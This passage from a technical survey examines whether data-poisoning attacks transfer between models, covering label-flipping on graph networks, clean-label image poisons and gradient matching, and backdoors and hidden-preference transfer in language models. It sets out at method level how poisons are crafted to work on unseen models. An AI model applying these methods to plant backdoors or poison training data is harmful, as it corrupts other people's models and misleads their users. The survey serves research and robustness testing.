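$$\hat Y_u = \hat X_u\,\big(\hat X_l^\top \hat X_l + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\hat X_l^\top H$$

Here $H$ is the table of training labels and $\lambda$ sets the strength of regularisation. $\hat X_l$ and $\hat X_u$ hold the features of the labelled and unlabelled nodes after averaging over neighbours. Everything except $H$ is fixed, so each changed label shifts the predictions by an amount that doesn't depend on the other changes. If the attacker has already decided which wrong label each node would get, they can find the best possible attack on the surrogate by calculating the harm from each change once and picking the most harmful ones. This doesn't work for changes to links, because the effect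 of each one depends on the others.

SGC-BIN transferred well to GCN, GAT and APPNP, and also to CPGCN and RTGNN, two defences designed for wrong labels. The RTGNN paper reported good results with up to 40% of labels wrong, but SGC-BIN did severe damage with 10% wrong.

It also harmed AblationGCN, which has a certificate against changes to node features. Changing 10% of the labels lowered its accuracy from 79.2% to 66.3% on Cora-ML and from 78.1% to 61.4% on Pubmed. The certificate doesn't cover labels, so these results don't contradict it.

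In the main experiments, the attacker knew the true labels of the test nodes, but using predicted labels instead made almost no difference to SGC-BIN. Hiding the graph's links from the attacker weakened the attack, raising accuracy on Cora-ML from 69.5% to 74.8% when 10% of labels were changed.

SGC-BIN changes labels only between two classes, which seems to help it transfer. When Lingam and colleagues let the attack use all seven classes and change 20% of the labels, a victim trained with the usual cross-entropy loss was 8.4 points more accurate than one trained with the surrogate's squared-error loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy victim was 0.8 points less accurate. Some of the seven-class attack's label changes exploited details of the surrogate that the victim didn't share.

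META is adaptive because it calculates meta-gradients through the victim's own training. But it was weaker than SGC-BIN on average, probably because its optimisation often got stuck, while SGC-BIN solved its simpler problem exactly. A tester should run both transferred and adaptive attacks, and judge the model by whichever attack does the most harm.

### What a sound transfer test needs

The tester should tune the victim model as its developer would, using only data the developer would have. Lingam and colleagues tried just 20 settings per model, and this made the MG attack, which earlier work had presented as the strongest, no better than random label changes at budgets of 5% and 15%. The tester should tune the undefended model in the same way. In the 2022 tests, tuning made the ordinary GCN more robust too, so comparing a tuned defence with an untuned GCN would exaggerate the defence's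 benefit.

Tests should also use several random splits of the data and several random seeds for training. Changes that PGD had found for a trained ProGNN worked after retraining only if the new model started from the same seed. Optimising the changes against several ProGNN models at once fixed this. Testing a single attack on a single new seed would have made ProGNN look much safer than it was. Repeated splits show when two attacks are too close to rank. With 5% of labels changed on Cora-ML, LAFAK left 76.4% accuracy and SGC-BIN 76.6%, but each figure had a standard deviation of about two points.

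Comparing an attack with random changes of the same budget shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choices. On OGB-arXiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers, accuracy was 66.9% after random changes to 5% of the labels and 66.7% after the MG attack. The SGC-BIN attack lowered it to 48.2%. Without the random baseline, MG's result might look like evidence that the model resists poisoning. In poisoning tests, the tester should also retrain the victim on the clean graph to measure how many predictions change without any attack.

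At least one attack should be adaptive, and its designer needs to show that it gets past the defence's main mechanism. For Jaccard-GCN, this means checking that the false links survive the filter. The 2022 tests included several attacks and used the strongest at each budget, which reduces the risk that a weak optimiser makes a defence look strong.

Finally, testers should report results for fixed weights and for retraining separately, and choose attacks suited to each. In the 2022 tests, PGD was the strongest global attack on models with fixed weights. Metattack and Meta-PGD were poorly suited to that task but were the strongest after retraining. A defence tested only with Metattack on fixed weights could therefore appear robust to both kinds of attack without being tested against a strong version of either.

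## Does the same hold for poisoned images and text?

An image classifier normally trains on one set of images and makes predictions on another, so poisoned training images can cause errors only through the weights the victim learns from them. A false link, by contrast, also changes the victim's input at prediction time. Image experiments therefore show more clearly whether changes chosen with one model can make another model learn the wrong thing.

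Most of these experiments are targeted. The attacker picks one test image, which they can't alter, and a wrong class for it. They then slightly alter a few training images of the wrong class, so that a model trained on them puts the target image in that class. The altered images keep their correct labels, so a person checking the dataset would see nothing wrong. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. An attacker could post the images online and wait for someone to collect them.

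### Copying the target's features

Most layers in an image network turn the image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer applies a linear rule to the features to choose a class. Developers with little data often take a network trained on a larger dataset, replace its last layer, and train only the new layer while freezing the rest. This is a form of transfer learning, a term unrelated to the transfer of attacks.

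Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, poisoned such a network with a single image. The attacker looks for the image

$$p = \arg\min_x\; \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

where $f$ gives an image's features, $t$ is the target image, and $b$ is an ordinary image of the wrong class. Minimising the distance between features makes the poison resemble the target to the network, while minimising the distance to $b$ keeps it looking like $b$ to a person. The setting $\beta$ balances the two aims.

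Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that told dogs from fish, using about 1,800 training images. It succeeded on all 1,099 test images they targeted, and overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2%. The new last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images, so it could always fit the poison. Fitting the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. This put the target on the wrong side too, because its features were almost the same as the poison's.

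This attacker knew the frozen layers exactly, so the result doesn't show transfer to an unseen network. The attack also depended on those layers staying frozen. When all the layers of a CIFAR-10 network could change, a single poison failed. The poison had resembled the target because of flaws in the early layers, and retraining with the correct label removed those flaws. The poison's features moved back among those of its own class, while the target's stayed where they were. A GCN can't similarly undo a false link, because it averages over whatever links it receives.

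Shafahi and colleagues got around this by using 50 poisons made from different images, each blended with a faint copy of the target. This made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. In another test, the attack made the network classify random airplanes as frogs 53% of the time, and 70% of the time for the airplanes it had been least confident about. The victim started from weights that the attacker knew, so these figures measure how often the attack survives retraining, not how often it transfers between architectures.

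### Surrounding the target

Copying the target's features works poorly when the attacker doesn't know the victim's layers, because different networks represent the same image with different features. A poison whose features match the target's in the surrogate will probably not match them in the victim.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, instead surrounded the target with several poisons. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with non-negative weights $c_j$ that add up to 1, any linear rule that puts every poison in the wrong class must also put the target there. For example, if two poisons have scores of 0.4 and 1.0 in favour of the wrong class and the target lies halfway between them, its score is 0.7.

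The attacker uses $m$ surrogates and $k$ poisons $x_j$, and minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\lVert f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\, f_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(t)\rVert^2}$$

where $f_i$ gives the features in surrogate $i$. Dividing by the size of the target's features stops any one surrogate from dominating the sum. The weights $c_{ij}$ can differ between surrogates, so the target only has to fall somewhere inside the region that the poisons enclose. That region is easier to hit in an unseen network than a single point.

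Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. While choosing the changes, they switched off random parts of each surrogate (dropout) so that the poisons had to work on many slightly different networks. The victims were eight networks with frozen layers, six with the same architectures as the surrogates but different weights, and two with architectures the attacker had not used. Each victim's last layer was trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned pictures of ships, and the attacker tried to make the victim classify a particular frog as a ship.

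In tests on 50 frog images, copying the target's features with the same surrogates succeeded at most half the time against each victim, while surrounding the target succeeded about half the time or more against most of them. A follow-up attack, *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), reached a success rate about 50% higher than the earlier surrounding attack on some victims.

The attack also worked when the surrogates and victims had learned their features from entirely separate images, even when no surrogate shared the victim's architecture. Graph experiments provide little evidence of this kind because the attacker usually sees all or part of the victim's training graph.

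Transfer nearly disappeared when the victims could adjust all their layers during the final training. The success rate was zero even for ResNet-50, which the attacker had used as a surrogate, so sharing an architecture was not enough to make the attack transfer. The rate was highest for ResNet-18, which the attacker had not used. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a network that generalises well can learn to tell the poisons from the target, and that ResNet-18 does this less well.

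Surrounding the target at several depths of the network, instead of only at the last layer, raised the success rate above 60% for every architecture among the surrogates. GoogLeNet, which differs more from the surrogates in design, remained very difficult to poison.

### Steering the training steps

The features that these attacks exploit can change during training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) targets the training steps instead. Training on the target image with the wrong label would teach the victim model the mistake, but the attacker can't add that mislabelled image to the training data, so they alter correctly labelled images until training on them changes the weights in a similar way.

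Let $g_t$ be the gradient, with respect to the model's weights, of the loss on the target image with the wrong label. Let $g_p$ be the gradient of the loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_t^\top g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose $g_t = (3, 4)$ and $g_p = (0.4, 0.3)$, which gives a cosine of 0.96. A training step of size 0.1 on the poisons changes the weights by $(-0.04, -0.03)$, and lowers the loss for the wrong label by about 0.24. Geiping and colleagues prove that this loss keeps falling as long as the two gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough.

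Demontis and colleagues measured gradient alignment by comparing how two models respond to the same change in the data, whereas Geiping and colleagues compared how two sets of images change the same model.

The attacker calculates both gradients on one trained network with fixed weights, but the victim starts from new random weights. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, differentiated through training steps, as Metattack does on graphs, and used 24 models. Geiping and colleagues calculated that it needed as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, compared with roughly one for gradient matching. They also found that gradient matching succeeded more often.

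On graphs, by contrast, Metattack lost almost all its effect without the term that accounts for the surrogate's training. The two results are compatible because gradient matching also accounts for training, by controlling the direction of individual steps without following the whole run.

Gradient matching was the first attack to cause a chosen error in modern networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet. It succeeded against a ResNet-34 after changing 0.1% of the images, with each pixel altered by fewer than 8 of 255 levels. In the main setting, the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its starting weights, the order of its training images, or the random crops and shifts that developers apply to them.

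To help the poisons transfer, Geiping and colleagues applied random crops, shifts and flips while choosing the changes, and kept the best of several attempts. Using several surrogate models gave a small but consistent improvement but took much more computation.

### Training on adversarial examples

The attacks described so far each target a single image. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, tried to ruin training as a whole. They altered training images to fool a network with fixed weights, as an evasion attacker would, and kept the correct labels. A classifier trained on the altered images could not classify natural ones. Their method did considerably more damage than earlier methods designed for poisoning. The owner of a dataset could use it for protection, by publishing images that people can view but that are useless for training.

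When Fowl and colleagues relabelled each image with the class they had pushed it towards, the images became useful for training again. This agrees with the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a classifier trained on perturbed images that looked mislabelled learned to recognise unperturbed ones.

A small model shows how the same images can have opposite effects. Suppose each image has a visible feature $r$, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a fragile feature $s$, which is 2 for dogs and −2 for cats. The perturbation reverses only $s$. The model scores an image as $ur + vs$, where a positive score means "dog", and both weights start at zero. Each training step on an image labelled "dog" adds $0.1r$ to $u$ and $0.1s$ to $v$, and a step on an image labelled "cat" subtracts those amounts. The table shows the result of ten steps on one picture of a dog.

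| Training image | Label | $u$ | $v$ | Score of an unaltered dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Dog | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Perturbed | Dog | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Perturbed | Cat | −1 | 2 | 3 |

With the correct label, the model learns to associate the fragile feature with the wrong class, so it misclassifies real dogs. With the label "cat", it learns to associate the visible feature with the wrong class but the fragile feature with the right one, and the fragile feature determines the prediction because it is stronger.

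A victim that does not use the fragile feature would have $v = 0$ and give the dog a score of 1, which is correct. This kind of poison should therefore transfer best to models that readily learn the surrogate's fragile features. The relabelling experiment supports this indirectly, because the architectures that learned the most from another network's perturbations were also the easiest to fool with that network's adversarial examples.

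This is the image attack most similar to training on a perturbed graph. The attacker chooses the changes against a model with fixed weights and leaves the labels correct, and the victim then trains on the misleading inputs. The effect resembles the harm Metattack does through the weights the victim learns.

However, fixing the surrogate's weights made Metattack much weaker, while adversarial examples made with fixed weights were stronger than earlier image poisons. The attacker's budget may explain part of this difference. The owner of an image dataset can alter every training example, but a graph attacker who changes 5% of links has to choose which parts of the training data to affect.

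### Which images are hard to poison

Studies of image poisoning once used different datasets, networks and limits, which made their success rates hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild and colleagues created a common benchmark. Gradient matching significantly outperformed other attacks in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that success rates fall sharply when the attacker must rely on a surrogate model.

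Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, trying to move each image into each of the nine other classes. For each attempt, they trained eight victim models from new random weights. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attempts worked on all eight victims and 17% worked on fewer than 40% of them.

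To predict which images would be hard to poison, the researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and scored each image by how often the networks classified it correctly over 40 passes through the data. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on the lowest-scoring images and 47% of the time on the highest-scoring ones.

Part of this gap may not come from the poison, because clean networks already misclassify many low-scoring images, sometimes as the class the attacker wants. Across all ten classes, this was true of 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong class. Xu and colleagues excluded these combinations when comparing wrong classes with one another.

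The choice of target mattered more when the attacker could alter fewer images. The table shows the success rate for images of dogs, which are generally easy to poison.

| Share of training images altered | Consistently classified correctly | Often misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

A network's confidence at the end of training did not reliably predict how hard an image was to attack. In one test, two groups of airplanes both had an average final confidence above 99.8%, but the attack succeeded 91% of the time on one group and 47% on the other, which networks had classified correctly more consistently throughout training.

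The pattern also held for VGG-13, a different architecture, but not for TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. Xu and colleagues think the networks trained on it had learned too little for their training history to be informative.

The attackers in these tests knew the victim's architecture, so the differences between targets did not come from a poison weakening in transfer. A transfer test that happened to use easy targets could make a poison seem to transfer better than it does.

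### Text poisons and models of other sizes

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller datasets. Someone could poison the data at either stage. In many studies, researchers try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

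*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer during pretraining. It aimed to let the owner of a dataset detect whether someone had trained a model on it. The altered text teaches the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although that pair never appears in the data.

They prepared the text using models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters, or learned weights, and trained new models of each size on it. Poisons made with a model of one size also worked on models of other sizes. The table shows the results for the smallest new model with four secrets. The middle column gives the probability that a model not trained on the data would do at least as well by luck.

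| Size of the surrogate | Probability by luck | Secrets learned, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.0008 | 1 |
| 360 million | 0.0000002 | 2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.00000000003 | 3 |

The number of secrets learned can be worked out from the reported probabilities. A secret counts as learned if the right token is among the model's ten most likely of 49,136, which happens by luck about once in 4,900 tries. The probabilities therefore exaggerate the trend, since the victim learned only one more secret with each larger surrogate.

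All the models had similar designs and used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues note that the poisons may not transfer to a victim model with a different tokenizer. The poisons were also easy to remove, because an existing quality filter flagged all of them.

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, where some sets of poisoned examples plant a backdoor much more reliably than others. They selected strong sets using Llama 3 8B and tried them on nine other models. On each model, they compared the best of ten selected sets with the best of ten random ones.

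The selected sets did better on six of the nine models for two types of backdoor, and on four of the nine for a third. A fair coin would land heads at least six times in nine tosses about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the advantage of selection transfers. The advantage was clear on Llama 3 8B itself, where, with the same number of trial runs, the selected sets averaged a 77% success rate, compared with 56% for the best random sets.

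These comparisons measure only the benefit of choosing examples with a surrogate. A random set can also plant a backdoor in an unseen model, so a small benefit doesn't mean the model is safe.

The victim's training procedure mattered too. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data, the selected sets stopped working on models that used all the data in every training step, but in some runs they still succeeded up to 71% of the time on models trained on small random batches. Testing only one training procedure could therefore miss a working backdoor.

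### Whether the models must share a base

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model picks up a trait from data that another model generated, even though the data have no visible connection to the trait. In one case, a model developed a preference for owls after training on strings of numbers generated by a model with that preference. The effect almost vanished when a Qwen model was trained on data generated by GPT-4o. This fits the explanation that both models must start from the same pretrained weights.

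A shared base model could matter for the same reason that gradient alignment does. If two models have the same weights, training on the same example changes those weights in the same direction. A pattern that carries a trait to a model with one set of weights may not carry it to a model with different weights.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a related effect that does transfer between unrelated models. They fine-tuned models on ordinary-looking answers written by another model that had a hidden preference for a person, country or religion. The preference carried over in nearly all combinations of two source models, four student models and four subjects. The table shows how often three other models expressed the preference after training on answers from Gemma 3 12B. The same models never expressed it after training on clean answers.

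| Student model | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

The strength of the effect is hard to predict from how closely the models are related. Gemma 4 comes from the same developer as the source model, but it learned the preference for Reagan least often. Qwen3 learned that preference almost every time but was the weakest of the three on Catholicism.

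These findings are compatible with those on subliminal learning because the two involve different data. Strings of numbers may carry a trait only through quirks of one set of weights, while ordinary answers can carry subtle differences in wording. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during pretraining. If so, the explanation resembles the one for images, where separately trained models share fragile features because they learned from similar data. However, Draganov and colleagues have not identified the features responsible, and in their main experiments the fine-tuning dataset consisted entirely of poisoned answers.

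### Larger victims

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on the effect of the victim model's size. The team, which included researchers from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic, pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison. They then trained each model on clean data to carry out tasks on a computer. The table shows how often the backdoor survived, for one type of poison and two types of trigger.

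| Parameters | Trigger found in ordinary use | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without poison never showed the behaviour. The poisoned models almost never showed it without the trigger, and they performed about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

A success here means the behaviour appeared at least once in 32 attempts at the same request. A model with an 8% chance per attempt would score about 93% on this test, so the figures don't measure how often a single attempt would trigger the backdoor.

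Models of all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The trend could therefore partly reflect how much training each model had for its size. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

The attacker in this study had no surrogate and knew nothing about the victim's architecture or tokenizer, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer from one model to another. It shows that some poisons don't need a surrogate, because any sufficiently capable language model can learn the association they introduce. Keeping a model's design secret therefore does little to protect it from such poisons.

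Larger language models also seem to suffer more from poison that has no particular target. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced part of the pretraining text with corrupted text and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

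where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned text. Both $C$ and $a$ were larger for larger models, and they also changed during training.

Halder and colleagues prove that under smooth conditions $a$ would generally be 2, so halving the share of poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Their explanation is that a model learns much of what it knows from rare examples, and staying sensitive to them also leaves it sensitive to poison.

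The trend with size doesn't hold consistently for images. When Zhu and colleagues trained surrogates and victims on separate images and froze the victims' features, larger networks were easier to poison, probably because they fitted their original training images more closely. When all the layers could change, smaller networks were easier to poison. A larger network can learn a poison more thoroughly, but it can also learn to separate it from the target.

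### What recurs, and what belongs to graphs

Attacks on all three types of data transfer better when the surrogate and the victim are similar, but a similar architecture is a poor measure of that similarity. An attack made with a GCN usually does the most damage to another GCN, and poisoned images rarely worked on GoogLeNet. But ResNet-50 resisted poisons made partly with ResNet-50, and Qwen3 learned some preferences from Gemma 3 more readily than Gemma 4 did. The features that both models learn seem to matter more than whether they share an architecture.

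Poisons also transfer better when the attacker tests them against variation in the victim. For images, attackers used several surrogates, dropout and random crops. For ProGNN on graphs, they chose changes that worked on several trained copies of the model. Each method stops the attacker from relying on details that will change when the victim trains.

In both images and graphs, examples on which a clean model is uncertain are easier to target. The text studies measured whole behaviours instead of errors on particular inputs, so they don't test this directly. Their results varied widely with the trigger and the subject.

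Retraining protects less against poisoning on transductive graphs than on images. An image poisoner who leaves the target untouched can influence its classification only through the model's weights, so retraining all the layers can sometimes defeat the attack. On a graph, the false neighbour remains after retraining and can still affect the target's classification directly.

Graphs also differ because their examples are linked and few are labelled. A few changes around labelled nodes can affect much of what a GCN learns, while altering a photograph changes only one training example. Budgets are therefore not comparable across data types. In ImageNet, 0.1% of the images is more than a thousand photographs, while 0.1% of the links in Cora is about five.
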